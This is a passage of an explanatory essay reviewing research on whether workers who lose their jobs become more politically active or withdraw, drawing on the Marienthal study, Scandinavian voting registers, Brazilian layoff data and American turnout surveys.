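# Do displaced workers organize politically or withdraw, and what decides it

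## What counts as organizing or withdrawing, and how each is measured

Political scientists and sociologists have studied since the 1930s how losing a job affects a person's participation in public life, through voting, protest, party work and the groups that unemployed people have built for themselves. People now also want to use this research to forecast the politics of job losses from AI. The two main terms in the debate are *mobilization* and *withdrawal*. Mobilization means taking more part in politics after losing work, by voting, protesting, joining or founding organizations, or running for office. Withdrawal means taking less part, by not voting, leaving groups or losing interest.

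Unemployed people vote less than people in work, even though they have an obvious reason to press a government for jobs or income. In *Beyond Opportunity Costs*, Aytaç, Rau and Stokes (2018) knew of no study in which the unemployed were more likely to vote. They also repeat a worry that the political scientist Radcliff raised in 1992, that a government may go unpunished for mismanaging the economy because the people with most cause to punish it don't vote. In *Economic Discontent as a Mobilizer*, Burden and Wichowsky (2014) describe the worry as incumbents being "underpenalized", and then argue against it.

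Steven Rosenstone, an American political scientist, gave the dispute its usual form in 1982. Azzollini (2021) sets out the two positions in *The Scar Effects of Unemployment on Electoral Participation*. The mobilization side expects unemployed people to vote more, because voting is a way to push the government into policies that create jobs. The withdrawal side expects them to vote less, because they are busy keeping "body and soul together", politics is a remote concern, and they have lost the colleagues they used to talk to. Rosenstone added that withdrawal should be greatest in the first weeks after the job loss, when chores such as applying for unemployment insurance crowd out politics, and should fade as the person adjusts.

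The two predictions contradict each other only if they concern the same people, the same political act and the same period. Much of the published disagreement is between studies of different people or different acts.

### Displaced workers and unemployed people

Most of the research is on unemployed people, who overlap only partly with displaced workers. A displaced worker is someone who lost a job because the employer closed, cut staff or replaced the work, and not through personal fault or choice. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) uses a similar definition, covering people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their position or shift was eliminated. By this definition, 7.4 million people were displaced from 2023 through 2025. By January 2026, 67.6% of them had work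 again, 19.3% were unemployed, and 13.1% were outside the labour force, neither working nor looking for work.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts people as unemployed in a given week if they had no work, were available for it and had looked for it in the past four weeks (people awaiting recall from a layoff need not look). Its *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts their number at 7.07 million in October 2026. Only 3.17 million of them had lost a job or finished a temporary one. The others had quit, had returned to the job market after time away, or were new to it.

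A survey that compares unemployed people with employed people will count about two-thirds of recently displaced workers as employed. More than half of its unemployed group will be people whom no employer let go. It may also leave out people who have stopped looking for work. Aytaç and colleagues, for instance, limit their American sample to people in the labour force. Such surveys are still useful, but applying their results to displaced workers requires some care.

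### Four outcomes that need not move together

Voting is the easiest outcome to count. Researchers can ask people whether they voted, as American interviewers do after each national election in the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the unemployment rate. Aytaç and colleagues used twenty rounds of it, with an average of about 112,000 interviews per round. But some people decline to answer and others say they voted when they didn't, which are two of the reasons Österman and Lindgren, in *Unemployment*, prefer Swedish registers to surveys. Researchers can also check each answer against the official voter file, or skip the interview and link a register of who voted to a register of who had work. They usually report the *turnout gap*, the difference in voting rates between unemployed people and otherwise similar employed people, in percentage points.

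People's own reports are usually the best available measure of protest and similar acts, such as signing petitions or contacting officials. These acts are also rare, so the estimates depend on a small number of people.

Official records sometimes show who belongs to parties and civic groups. Barros and Schmeißer (2024), in *Job Loss and Political Entry*, linked the employment records of Brazil's formal workforce to the country's lists of party members and local candidates. More than 16 million Brazilians, about 11% of the electorate, belonged to a party in 2020. Voting is compulsory for most adults there, so joining a party or running for the local council is a better sign of political engagement than voting.

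The fourth outcome is the *jobless organization*, a group whose members are mainly unemployed and which makes demands on their behalf. Voter files and party lists do not record such groups, and the evidence comes mostly from histories of particular movements. These histories cover groups that formed, so they cannot be used to count the places with just as many jobless people where none did. A jobless organization can form even if the typical unemployed person does not join. One per cent of the Americans unemployed in October 2026 would be about 70,000 people, enough for a sizeable movement even if the other 99% had given up on politics.

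These outcomes sometimes move in opposite directions. Ojeda, Michener and Haselswerdt (2024), in *The Politics of Personal Crisis*, counted the crises, including job loss and eviction, that Americans reported from the past year in large surveys from 2018 and 2020. Turnout, which they checked against voter files, was about one percentage point lower for each additional crisis unrelated to the pandemic. Protesting and contacting officials rose with the number of crises in all four datasets that covered them. Ojeda and colleagues suspect that different people account for the two patterns, and think it unlikely that the same people are replacing voting with protest. They measured crises at a single point in time, and job loss was only one of many crises they counted, so the study is better evidence that the outcomes diverge than of how a layoff affects any of them.

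Adman's *Unemployment, workplace democracy and political participation* found a different mixture in Sweden in the late 1990s, using interviews from a representative sample of 1,460 residents. Unemployed people voted less, contacted politicians less and took less part in activities such as petitions than employed people of similar social standing, but the two groups did not differ in party activity. Adman thinks earlier researchers found no effect of unemployment after allowing for social standing partly because they had often added different kinds of participation together. The two studies found differences in opposite directions for protest-like acts, but they cover different countries and decades and count different acts, with Adman's category including signing a petition.

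### Selection, and three ways around it

Comparing turnout among unemployed and employed people doesn't show how job loss affects voting, because people who lose jobs already differed from those who keep them. This problem is called *selection*. For example, young people and people with little schooling lose jobs more often, and they vote less in any case. Turnout could therefore be fifteen percentage points lower among unemployed people even if job loss stopped no one from voting.

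The size of the problem is clearest in Norway. Grøtting (2024), in *From Layoffs to Ballot Boxes*, a master's thesis in economics, followed 977,404 people aged 25 to 62 through the elections of 2015, 2017 and 2019, with official records of who voted and monthly records of who was out of work. The starting point is the plain comparison:

vote = *a* + Φ × unemployed + ε

Here "vote" is 1 for a person who voted and 0 for one who did not, "unemployed" is 1 for an unemployed person and 0 for an employed one, *a* is the turnout of employed people, and ε is everything else that affects whether a person votes. Φ is the raw difference in turnout between unemployed and employed people. It would be the effect of unemployment only if people became unemployed at random. In Grøtting's data, Φ is −14.3 percentage points. Controlling for age, sex, education, income, immigrant background, municipality and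 election reduces the gap to −3.1 points.

The last step is to give every person a baseline of their own, writing *i* for the person and *t* for the election:

vote*ᵢₜ* = *aᵢ* + β × unemployed*ᵢₜ* + controls + ε*ᵢₜ*

The term *aᵢ* absorbs whatever stays the same about a person over the period, such as upbringing, temperament or a chronic illness, even if no register records it. β is then estimated from people whose situation changed between elections, by comparing each person with themselves at other elections (a *within-person comparison*). The estimate is now +2.5, meaning that the same Norwegian was slightly more likely to vote when unemployed than when not. Grøtting also found that people who were unemployed at a later election had already voted less at earlier ones, before that spell of unemployment, which is direct evidence of selection.

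The evidence is too mixed to conclude that unemployment raises turnout. *Unemployment, workplace socialization, and electoral participation* (Österman and Brännlund, 2023) also followed the same people over time, in Sweden, across nine elections between 1970 and 2018, and found a modest negative effect, mainly among the young. Grøtting attributes part of the disagreement to yearly employment data, which cannot separate people who lost their jobs before an election from people who lost them later the same year. That is plausible, but the Norwegian evidence covers only three elections, in 27 municipalities. The two studies differ more in the direction of the effect than in its size. Grøtting summarizes the Swedish and British within-person estimates as drops of roughly 1.5 to 3 points, so whether unemployment raises or lowers turnout, its effect is small next to the raw difference of 14 points.

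If an illness or divorce between two elections causes someone to lose their job and stop voting, a within-person comparison will make the job loss look like the reason they stopped voting. The comparison also does not by itself separate dismissed workers from those who quit.

The *mass-layoff design* deals with much of this, because a firm that sheds a large part of its staff is not reacting to one employee's divorce. Barros and Schmeißer proceed as follows. They find firms with mass layoffs and take the workers who lost their jobs there. They pair each with a worker at another firm who kept their job that year and who matches on sex, education, age, wage, years in the job and size of firm. Then they compare changes:

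effect = (after − before, dismissed workers) − (after − before, matched workers)

The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups and any trend they share. It works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the layoff. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the trends were parallel before the layoff, and in Brazil they were. Dismissed workers then became over 12% more likely than the matched workers to join a party. That figure is relative to a low starting rate, not an increase of 12 percentage points.

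Even in a mass layoff, managers may choose whom to keep, but Barros and Schmeißer tested for this and do not think it explains their results. They also adjust for local shocks and changes in local politics, which is right for measuring how a layoff affects the person who loses the job. However, this adjustment largely removes the layoff's effects on the whole town, such as angry meetings or visits from candidates, from the estimate.

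Another method uses the timing of job loss. *Does Unemployment Make People More Likely to Vote* (Washington Monthly, 2012) compares Americans who lost their jobs one to four weeks before Election Day with those who lost theirs one to four weeks after it. The two groups should be very similar, except that only the first had lost their jobs by the time of the vote. The comparison covers only the first month without work, when Rosenstone expected withdrawal to be greatest, and it can mislead if workers expect to be dismissed.

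### Why a town can mobilize while its jobless withdraw

Many researchers compare places rather than people, testing whether turnout rises where unemployment rises. Their results can conflict with how turnout changes among the people who lose their jobs.

A hypothetical town has 10,000 people in the labour force, all entitled to vote. Unemployment rises from 5% to 10% between two elections. Turnout among unemployed people is 45% in both elections, while turnout among employed people rises from 60% to 62%. We assume for now that the people who lose their jobs had voted at the same rate as other employed people.

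| Group | People | Votes at first election | Votes at second election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed at both elections | 500 | 225 | 225 |
| Lost their jobs in between | 500 | 300 | 225 |
| Employed at both elections | 9,000 | 5,400 | 5,580 |
| Whole town | 10,000 | 5,925 | 6,030 |

Turnout in the town has risen from 59.25% to 60.3%, even though each newly jobless person's probability of voting has fallen from 60% to 45%. The newly jobless cast 75 fewer votes in total, while people who kept their jobs cast 180 more. A researcher who had only the town totals would correctly report mobilization in the town, but it would be an error to attribute it to the unemployed.

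Selection makes the figures even harder to interpret. Suppose instead that turnout among the 500 had always been 45%, and that nobody in town changed their voting habits. Turnout among employed people would still rise from 60% to about 60.8%, because 500 less regular voters had left the group. Researchers can distinguish this from a real change in behaviour only with records that follow the same people from one election to the next.

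Real data can show the same pattern as the table. In European surveys from 26 countries, Azzollini found that people who had been unemployed for long periods in the past were less likely to vote, while turnout was slightly higher in regions with more unemployment. American researchers have reported a similar difference between county-level and individual-level results.

A few conditions might decide whether a displaced worker organizes or withdraws. They include how much time, money and confidence the person has after losing the job, whom the person blames, and whether many people nearby are also out of work. It may also matter whether a party takes up the issue and whether the people affected have *leverage*, meaning the ability to cause an employer or government harm that it would make concessions to avoid. To organize, workers also need an organization to join or someone willing to start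 one.

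## Time, money and confidence after a job loss

A job loss leaves a person with more free time and less money. It should make people more politically active if those in work stay out of politics mainly because they are busy, and less active if politics takes money, confidence and the company of colleagues. Researchers first studied this closely in an Austrian village in the early 1930s, and their account of how its people gave up on public life still shapes the debate.

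### The closed factory at Marienthal

Marienthal, a village about twenty miles south-east of Vienna, grew up around a single textile factory. The factory closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930, and its owners kept sixty men on to dismantle part of it. Two years later, 367 of the village's 478 households had nobody in work. Nearly all of them lived on unemployment payments, and incomes averaged about a quarter of normal wages.

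For *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel wanted both figures and close knowledge of daily life. Between late 1931 and May 1932, their team opened a file on every family, recorded the life stories of 62 people, and asked 80 people to write down how they had spent a day. They also collected library, club, newspaper and election records. The team's rule was that nobody should be there only to observe, so they handed out clothes, taught a dressmaking course, ran a free clinic and joined the local political organizations, taking notes throughout. Lotte Danzinger, a young psychologist who lived in the village for about six weeks, did most of the fieldwork, according to *The Marienthal Study* by the Archives for the History of Sociology in Austria.

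Before the closure, this was a very political place. The workers had a strong Social Democratic party, a works council with a history of strikes, and a clubhouse that party members had built in their spare time. Most of the records for the following years show a decline in political activity.

| Activity | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Library loans | 1929–31 | −49% |
| Subscriptions to the *Arbeiterzeitung*, the Social Democrats' main newspaper | 1927–30 | −60% |
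| Subscriptions to the *Kleine Blatt*, a lighter paper with the same politics | 1927–30 | −27% |
| Social Democratic Party members | 1927–31 | −33% |
| German nationalist athletic club members | 1927–31 | −52% |
| German nationalist glee club members | 1927–31 | −62% |
| Workers' cycling club members | 1927–31 | none |
| Social Democratic cremation society members | 1927–31 | +19% |

Cost does not explain why people withdrew. The library had stopped charging for loans, and the clubs had cut their fees for unemployed members to almost nothing. The *Arbeiterzeitung* charged unemployed readers only four groschen a copy, yet the *Kleine Blatt*, which cost ten, kept far more of its readers. A local party official who used to read every line of the *Arbeiterzeitung* told the researchers, "now I just flip through it and then throw it away". The clubs that kept their members offered practical benefits.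 The cremation society spared families a funeral bill, and the cycling club helped with the insurance that cyclists needed by law.

Jahoda and colleagues write that the library mainly lost readers, but they also report that loans per reader fell from 3.23 to 1.60, which is enough to account for the whole drop in loans. If both numbers are right, about as many people used the library as before, and each borrowed about half as many books. That would still be a loss of interest, but a milder one than if people had stopped using the library.

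Turnout and the Social Democrats' share of the vote hardly changed. Turnout was 92% in 1929, 94% in 1930 and 92% in 1932, and the party took 80%, 80% and 79% of the vote. Voting was compulsory in Austria, so we can't infer from turnout whether people still wanted to vote. But the party kept its voters despite losing a third of its members. The members who stayed active were often those with jobs. Only seven of the 37 members of the Young Socialist Workers were unemployed, and one of the group's officers gave up politics entirely after losing his job.

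### What the people of Marienthal lost besides pay

The team visited the hundred families who most needed help and distinguished four attitudes. *Unbroken* families kept an orderly home, made plans and went on looking for work. *Resigned* families also kept order and looked after their children, but they had no plans and had cut their wants to the bare minimum. Families *in despair* ran their homes just as carefully but believed that all effort was useless. *Apathetic* families had stopped looking after the household. For the village as a whole, Jahoda and colleagues judged that 23% of families were unbroken, 70% resigned, and 7% in despair or apathetic. So most people in Marienthal were still managing at home, but they had given up on the future and on most of life outside the home.

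Families' attitudes varied with their incomes, though the differences in income were small. Unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per adult (counting women and children as fractions of a man), while families in despair or apathy had between 19 and 25. The smallest gap between the unbroken families and the others was nine schillings, which bought about 14 kilograms of cheap flour. Some of the poorest families were poor because the husband drank or had left, and they might have been in trouble even without the closure, so these figures don't prove that a little more money would have kept more people from giving up.

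Two of the men differed in how well their confidence held up. One had studied, worked his way up and felt sure that a man of his ability would be safe. In his first year without work he wrote 130 job applications and got no replies. When the researchers met him, he spent half the day in bed and hardly left the house. The other, who had led the works council, still held political posts and said they kept him busy because everybody came to him for advice. Both men had the same income per head, one schilling a day. The second man's political work seems to have given him some of what the factory had given him before, but with only two cases we can't rule out that he was more resilient to begin with.

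The team noticed late in their stay that the men crossed the main street more slowly than the women and stopped more often on the way. They found a hidden spot, got out a stopwatch and measured it. The women still had households to run, and Jahoda and colleagues described them as unpaid rather than unemployed. The men had nothing they needed to be on time for. Oscar Oeser, summarizing the study in 1939, reported that 88 out of 100 men carried no watch and that people came late even to meals. (Oeser also wrote that the political clubs disappeared, which goes too far, since the Social Democrats kept two-thirds of their members.)

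Jahoda later returned to these observations and argued that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, regular contact with people outside the family, a share in a common purpose, a position in society, and a need to be active. Political activity depends on most of the same things. A branch meeting needs people who arrive on time, have discussed the news with someone, and believe that their presence makes a difference. On this account, the extra time after a job loss is of little use for politics, because people have also lost the routine that helped them use their time.

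### What one village cannot show

Nobody studied a similar village whose factory had stayed open. Jahoda and colleagues also point out that they had no comparison with places where only some people were out of work, and that an unemployed person in a big town might behave differently. Sixty of the village's nearly 1,500 people had emigrated since 1930, 47 of them under forty. That is too few to explain the fall in party membership, but they may have included the most energetic people, who were the most likely to organize something.

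The closure at Marienthal took away the villagers' work and most of their income at once, so the study can't separate the effects of idleness from those of hunger. In a foreword to the 1971 American edition, Lazarsfeld emphasized idleness. He contrasted Austria's cash payments with the American work programmes of the 1930s, which gave people tasks, and guessed that the early Nazi movement gained by taking unemployed men into barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary training. Jahoda and colleagues themselves remarked that the village's calm contradicted everything then happening in Germany, which makes it hard to generalize from Marienthal.

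Lazarsfeld also admitted that the team had never explained how it chose its sample and had developed the four attitudes by intuition. Clavey (2019), in *Resiliency or Resignation*, argues that admirers of the study have largely overlooked its political origins. The researchers came from Social Democratic Vienna, where many people on the left expected mass unemployment to produce revolt. Any bias the team had was probably towards finding rebellion, which makes their report of the opposite somewhat easier to believe.

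The American political scientists Kay Schlozman and Sidney Verba surveyed urban workers in 1976 and published the results in *Injury to Insult* (1979). Unemployed people took less part in politics than people with jobs, but most of the difference disappeared when Schlozman and Verba compared people of similar background, so it may have reflected who becomes unemployed more than the effects of unemployment itself. Grøtting takes arguments from the book for both sides of the debate: unemployment frees up time for politics, but it can also feel like a personal failure and weaken people's trust in their own political judgment.

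### Voting records from Sweden and Norway

Registers that follow the same people across elections avoid much of the selection problem, but they don't record confidence or how people spent their days, so researchers have to infer both from whose participation changes and when.

The Swedish study by Österman and Brännlund is the best modern support for the Marienthal view. They found a modest fall in turnout, which also appeared among people who had lost a relatively well-paid job. Grøtting estimates a fall of 1.5 to 3 percentage points for Sweden and Britain, so perhaps two or three of every hundred people who lose their jobs don't vote when they otherwise would have.

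Lost income and added free time do not easily explain why this effect is concentrated among the young. A fifty-year-old with a mortgage loses at least as much income as a twenty-three-year-old and gains just as many free hours. The pattern makes more sense if people form the habit of voting in their first years of adult life, partly at work, and then keep it. Losing a job later would then do little to change that habit. *Off to a Bad Start* (Emmenegger, Marx and Schraff, 2017) similarly criticizes the resource explanation for ignoring a person's stage of life.

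Österman and Brännlund found that turnout fell less among people who had previously worked where most of their colleagues voted, a further hint that colleagues influence voting. Grøtting notes, however, that this difference was not statistically significant, so it could easily be chance. Research on Swedish candidates provides better evidence that political participation spreads through workplaces. According to Uppsala University's *Workplace Networks Open the Door to Political Appointments* (2025), having one more politician among ten colleagues raises a person's likelihood of standing at the next election by about 12%. People who lose their jobs lose these contacts as well, although union membership may preserve some of them.

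In Norway, where Grøtting found that turnout rose instead, the increase falls from 2.5 points to 2.1 after accounting for earlier spells out of work, and it fades quickly. A spell in the year before the election that was over by polling day adds only 0.7 points, one that ended a year earlier adds 0.3, and anything more than two years back adds nothing. This looks like a response to a person's present situation, such as having a free afternoon or a strong reason to care who wins, rather than a political awakening, which ought to last longer. It also doesn't look like the slow loss of interest in Marienthal, since people who had spent most of the past year unemployed were somewhat more likely to vote than people who had been out of work for only a few months of it.

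Lack of time keeps some Norwegians from voting. In a survey that Grøtting cites, taken after the 2019 election, about half of nonvoters said they didn't have the time, and about half said they didn't know enough about the parties. Unemployment could help with both problems by giving people more time to vote and to learn about the parties.

Grøtting tested whether the yearly Swedish employment data could help explain why two countries as similar as Sweden and Norway had opposite results. Österman and Brännlund had used a rule to infer from November records who was out of work at the September election. Grøtting applied this rule to Norwegian data and checked it against the monthly records. The rule missed 22% of the cases of unemployment in an election month, and 36% of the people it classed as unemployed had work. Using it reduced the estimated effect from 2.5 points to 0.9.

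The measurement problem is large, but the Norwegian effect stayed positive even with the cruder records, so something else must explain the rest of the difference between Norway and Sweden. Grøtting mentions Norway's relatively generous unemployment benefits and Sweden's higher unemployment, but neither explanation has been properly tested.

Another reason for caution about the Norwegian figure is that Grøtting's main calculation holds income constant, so it compares being in work with being out of work at the same income. If a fall in income discourages people from voting, the calculation leaves out that part of the effect. Unemployment still raised turnout when Grøtting reran the Swedish method, which does not hold income constant. Holding income constant therefore doesn't seem to determine the direction of the effect, though it may well change its size.

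Two studies cited by Barros and Schmeißer, Jungkunz and Marx (2022) and Geys and Sørensen (2025), found that turnout did not respond to changes in income. If that is right, the drop in Swedish turnout probably has more to do with lost routine and colleagues than with lost pay. But most changes in income are much smaller than those in Marienthal, and I would not expect someone living on a quarter of their old wage to react like someone whose income dipped for a year.

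### Party members and candidates in Brazil

Barros and Schmeißer's study of Brazilian layoffs is the strongest evidence against general withdrawal. It covers 944,214 workers aged 25 to 50 who lost permanent full-time jobs in private firms between 2009 and 2011. The firms that laid them off each had at least 30 workers and dismissed at least 30% of them in a year. The study follows these workers, and matched workers who kept their jobs, through the local elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020.

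The dismissed workers' earnings fell by 45% in the first year after the layoffs, and seven years later they were still 15 percentage points less likely to have a formal job. Yet they joined parties and ran for local councils more often than workers who had stayed in work. The increase in candidacies among dismissed workers was 6% at the first election and 28% two elections later, perhaps because a campaign takes time to prepare and people who have run once often run again.

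To turn these percentages into absolute effects, we multiply the relative rise by the rate among the comparison workers:

0.28 × 0.229% = 0.064 percentage points

That is 64 additional candidates for every 100,000 dismissed workers. The table does the same for the other results.

| Outcome | Rate among comparison workers | Relative rise | Rise in percentage points | Extra people per 100,000 dismissed |
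|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining a party, per four-year election cycle | 1.407% | 12.4% | 0.175 | 175 |
| Running for council, average of three elections | 0.229% | 18.1% | 0.041 | 41 |
| Running for council, first election | 0.229% | 6% | 0.014 | 14 |
| Running for council, two elections later | 0.229% | 28% | 0.064 | 64 |

Over all three election cycles, the layoffs led to about 525 additional party registrations per 100,000 dismissed workers, or one for every 190. Although this effect is small, a few dozen new members may still be quite valuable to a party that needs activists in a town with a closed factory.

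Every group that Barros and Schmeißer examined became more politically active after a job loss, but the increase was smallest among the least educated. Losing a job raised the rates of joining a party and running for office by about 25% among workers with a university education, and by less than 10% among those who had not finished high school. The candidates whom layoffs brought into politics were younger and more often women than the workers in the sample who would have run anyway. They also had more schooling, averaging 12.0 years compared with 10.9.

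### The opportunity-cost argument

Barros and Schmeißer explain their results through *opportunity cost*, which is what a person gives up by doing one thing instead of another. An engineer who spends a day a week on a council campaign gives up a day's pay. After a layoff, she has less pay to give up, so the opportunity cost of political activity is lower.

Their model describes a person who could spend a share *h* of their working time on politics. The person's wage is *w*, politics would bring benefits worth *b* if they did it full time, and getting started costs *c*. Someone in work enters politics if

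*h*(*b* − *w*) − *c* ≥ 0

After a layoff, the person finds new work with probability *λ*, at a wage *w′* that is no higher than before. With probability 1 − *λ* they stay out of work and can give all their time to politics. They now enter if

*λ*[*h*(*b* − *w′*) − *c*] + (1 − *λ*)(*b* − *c*) ≥ 0

Subtracting the first expression from the second gives the change in the net benefit of entering politics:

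*h*(*w* − *λw′*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *λ*)*b*

The first part is the effect of lost pay, which matters most for people whose political work would take up a lot of time. The second is the effect of free time. Suppose a person earns a wage of 100, politics is worth 60 to them, the starting cost is 5, and they would give politics a tenth of their time. While they are employed, the net benefit of taking part is 0.1 × (60 − 100) − 5 = −9, so they stay out. If they are laid off and have a 60% chance of a new job paying 80, the lost pay adds 5.2 and the free time adds 21.6. The net benefit rises to 17.8, so they take part.

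Neither part can be negative, so in this model a layoff never makes politics less attractive. This result depends on the assumption that the benefits, *b*, and the starting cost, *c*, are the same before and after the layoff. In Marienthal, both seem to have changed a great deal. For someone who has lost their confidence, their routine and the colleagues who might have nominated them, *c* is higher and *b* is lower. The opportunity-cost argument explains why some displaced workers become more active, but not how many others find politics harder than before.

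Two of its predictions do fit the Brazilian data. Candidacies rose by more than 30% among the fifth of workers who could expect to lose the most income, and not at all among the fifth who could expect to lose the least. They also rose by more than 30% in the municipalities with the highest limit on councillors' pay, with no clear effect where the limit was lowest. Party joining followed neither pattern, as we would expect, because ordinary members receive no salary and need not give up much working time.

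Barros and Schmeißer studied the role of time using a rule in Brazil's unemployment insurance. A dismissed worker can claim benefits only if at least 16 months have passed since the last layoff for which they claimed. Workers laid off a few days too early get nothing, while those laid off a few days later can draw three to five months of payments, worth on average about 80% of their former wage. The researchers compared workers laid off within 60 days of the cutoff on either side, who should be otherwise similar.

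Eligible workers were employed for about three weeks less over the following four years and earned about 2,200 reais less, which the benefits roughly made up for. They were also 0.15 percentage points more likely to join a party in the next two election cycles, on a base of 3.47%. The increase was concentrated among people with at least 12 years of schooling, who became 6.2% more likely to join a party and 13% more likely to run for office. Less educated workers showed no clear change.

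Barros and Schmeißer conclude that time made the difference, since total income was about the same for both groups. I find this only partly convincing. Three weeks is not much time, and the benefits also arrive in the first months, when people without them may be desperate for any job. A few months without worrying about the rent could encourage someone to go to a party meeting as much as free hours could. Either way, the result suggests that secure benefits can make people more politically active, and it goes against the idea that people must be desperate before they act. It may also help explain why free time did so little for the people of Marienthal, who were much poorer.

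Free time also can't explain why the effect lasted so long. Dismissed workers were still joining parties at a higher rate nine years after the layoff, when many had long been back at work. Lower earnings could explain this, and so could what Brazilian parties offer their members.

### Fewer voters and more party members

In Brazil, joining a party can be a way of looking for work. Winning parties often reward their supporters with public jobs, and dismissed workers who already belonged to a party were more likely to find one of these jobs. Barros and Schmeißer cite research in which unelected council candidates were about 15 percentage points more likely to have a public-sector job if the party they supported came to power. A council seat pays about 2.5 times the average local wage and requires attendance on only about four days a month, so a councillor can hold another job. Running is cheap,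 with the median candidate putting in only 168 reais (about 34 dollars) of their own money.

The choice of party fits this explanation. Joining rose by 24% in the party of the mayor elected before the layoffs, and by 11.6% in the others. The mayor's party is the most likely to have jobs to give away, and we would expect workers who joined mainly in anger to avoid it. We shouldn't dismiss all the new members as job hunters, since membership rose in parties of the left, centre and right, and dismissed workers also became more likely to donate to campaigns. But someone who joins a party to find a job has not necessarily been mobilized in the sense of wanting to change what the government does.

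Even if the Brazilian effect were entirely political, it would not contradict the Swedish one. Suppose both effects held in a country with 100,000 displaced workers. If turnout among them fell by 2 percentage points, 2,000 would stop voting. At the Brazilian rates, 175 more would join a party in each election cycle and about 41 more would run for the council. Most would carry on as before. A headline comparing "a 2-point fall" with "a 12% rise" would make the change involving fewer people look like the larger one.

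The two studies also cover different people. In Sweden the fall in voting came mostly from the young, while the Brazilian sample leaves out everybody under 25 and everybody without a permanent full-time job. Among those who remain, the educated responded most. A layoff could stop a 22-year-old warehouse worker from ever getting into the habit of voting and push a 40-year-old accountant into local politics.

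We can't tell from the Brazilian study how layoffs affect the wish to vote. Most adults in Brazil have to vote, so people who have lost all interest in politics may still do so, much as the people of Marienthal did. We therefore can't rule out that many of the dismissed workers withdrew from politics in every way the law allowed, while a few joined parties.

It is also hard to say how far the rise in party joining would apply in other countries. In Sweden, where Uppsala University describes workplace networks as an entry point into party politics, a layoff might prevent more political careers than it starts. Barros and Schmeißer believe theirs is the first study of layoffs and political entry to use individual records on a large scale, so no comparable result exists yet from a country where voting is voluntary and parties have few jobs to hand out.

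## Blame, stigma and the unemployment rate nearby

Long-term unemployed people vote almost as often as employed people in some elections and much less often in others. Time, money and confidence don't fully explain this, and part of the reason may be whom they blame for losing their jobs. A machinist who thinks her firm let her go for being too slow will probably keep quiet about it. If she thinks the government let her industry collapse, she has a reason to vote against it.

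Psychologists say that people who lose a job look for an explanation. If they blame their own failings, they tend to feel guilt, shame and sadness, which are called withdrawal emotions because people who feel them avoid others and do less. If they blame someone else, they tend to feel anger, which makes people more confident and readier to take risks.

Aytaç and colleagues, who build on this research, list four conditions that turn a setback into anger: something blocks a person from getting what they want, they don't deserve it, somebody's deliberate action caused it, and they can do something about it. A layoff meets the first condition on its own. The others depend largely on what the person sees and hears afterwards, including how many neighbours are also out of work and whether any politician talks about it.

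### Twenty American elections

Aytaç and colleagues estimated the turnout gap between unemployed and employed people in each of twenty national elections from 1974 to 2014, leaving out 1988 for lack of data. They compared people of similar age, schooling, income and race, and accounted for how many weeks the unemployed had been out of work. In all twenty elections, unemployed people were less likely to report voting, although the difference was not statistically significant in 1996 and 1998.

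Aytaç and colleagues then looked at whether the gap shrank for people who had been out of work longer, as Rosenstone had found in 1974. They call this recovery a *bounce-back* and found it in eleven elections, all held when unemployment was above 5.7%.

| Unemployment | Elections | Drop in turnout at the start of a spell | Bounce-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5.7% | 1974, 1976, 1978, 1982, 1984, 1986, 1990, 1992, 2002, 2010, 2014 | about 3 to 9 points | yes |
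| Above 5.7% | 1980, 2008, 2012 | about 4 to 6 points | no |
| Below 5.7% | 1994, 1996, 1998, 2000, 2004, 2006 | about 4 to 9 points | no |

The ranges are rough conversions of the yearly coefficients in the study's appendix, *Supporting Information for Beyond Opportunity Costs*. The drop was largest in 1978 and 1994 and smallest in 2010.

Unemployment was highest in 1982 and lowest in 2000, yet the initial drop in voting was almost the same, at 7.6 points in 1982 and 7.0 in 2000. But in 1982, people who had been out of work for 11 to 14 weeks were 3.8 points more likely to vote than people in their first month of unemployment. In 2000 they were only 1.1 points more likely, which could easily be chance.

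A model that pools all twenty elections, with just over a million observations, shows how much the unemployment rate matters. It divides the time out of work into eight steps, from one to four weeks (step 1) to a year or more (step 8):

recovery per step = −0.0095 + 0.0041 × unemployment rate

On the same scale, the initial drop is 0.217. At 4% unemployment, the recovery is 0.0069 per step, or 0.055 after eight steps, which is about a quarter of the drop. The recovery after eight steps is about 70% of the drop at 7% unemployment and slightly more than the whole drop at 10%.

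These figures compare different people at one moment and do not follow anyone through unemployment. In a recession even sought-after workers can take a year to find a job, so the long-term unemployed may include more regular voters than in good times. Aytaç and colleagues checked for this and found that the unemployed were similar in age, sex, schooling and income in high- and low-unemployment years, and that the unemployment rate when people lost their jobs did not explain the bounce-back. But the survey doesn't record whether people used to vote, so these checks can't rule this out.

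### Three explanations for the bounce-back

Rosenstone thought that people return to politics once they have dealt with the chores that follow a job loss. This doesn't explain why their return depends on the unemployment rate, since applying for benefits shouldn't take up more of someone's year in a boom than in a recession. Aytaç and colleagues also cite time-use surveys in which jobless Americans watch more television, sleep more and spend more time looking after family than those with jobs, so they don't seem too busy to vote.

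The second explanation is shared fate. People who know that many others are out of work may stop seeing their own job loss as a personal failure. Southwell (1988), in *The Mobilization Hypothesis and Voter Turnout in Congressional Elections*, suggested that people may be more likely to vote once they see their personal problems as social ones. The best evidence comes from Incantalupo (2012), who compared Americans laid off just before Election Day with those laid off just after. Losing a job made people less likely to vote in states with low unemployment and more likely to vote in states with high unemployment. People who had quit their jobs did not show this pattern, so free time is unlikely to explain it.

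This result is hard to reconcile with the twenty-election study, in which the newly unemployed voted less even in 1982. The different comparison groups may explain the conflict. Incantalupo compared people who had just lost a job with people about to lose one, while Aytaç and colleagues compared the newly unemployed with employed people in general. Part of the seven-point drop that Aytaç and colleagues found is therefore probably selection, meaning that people who lose jobs were already less likely to vote, as Grøtting's Norwegian records also suggest.

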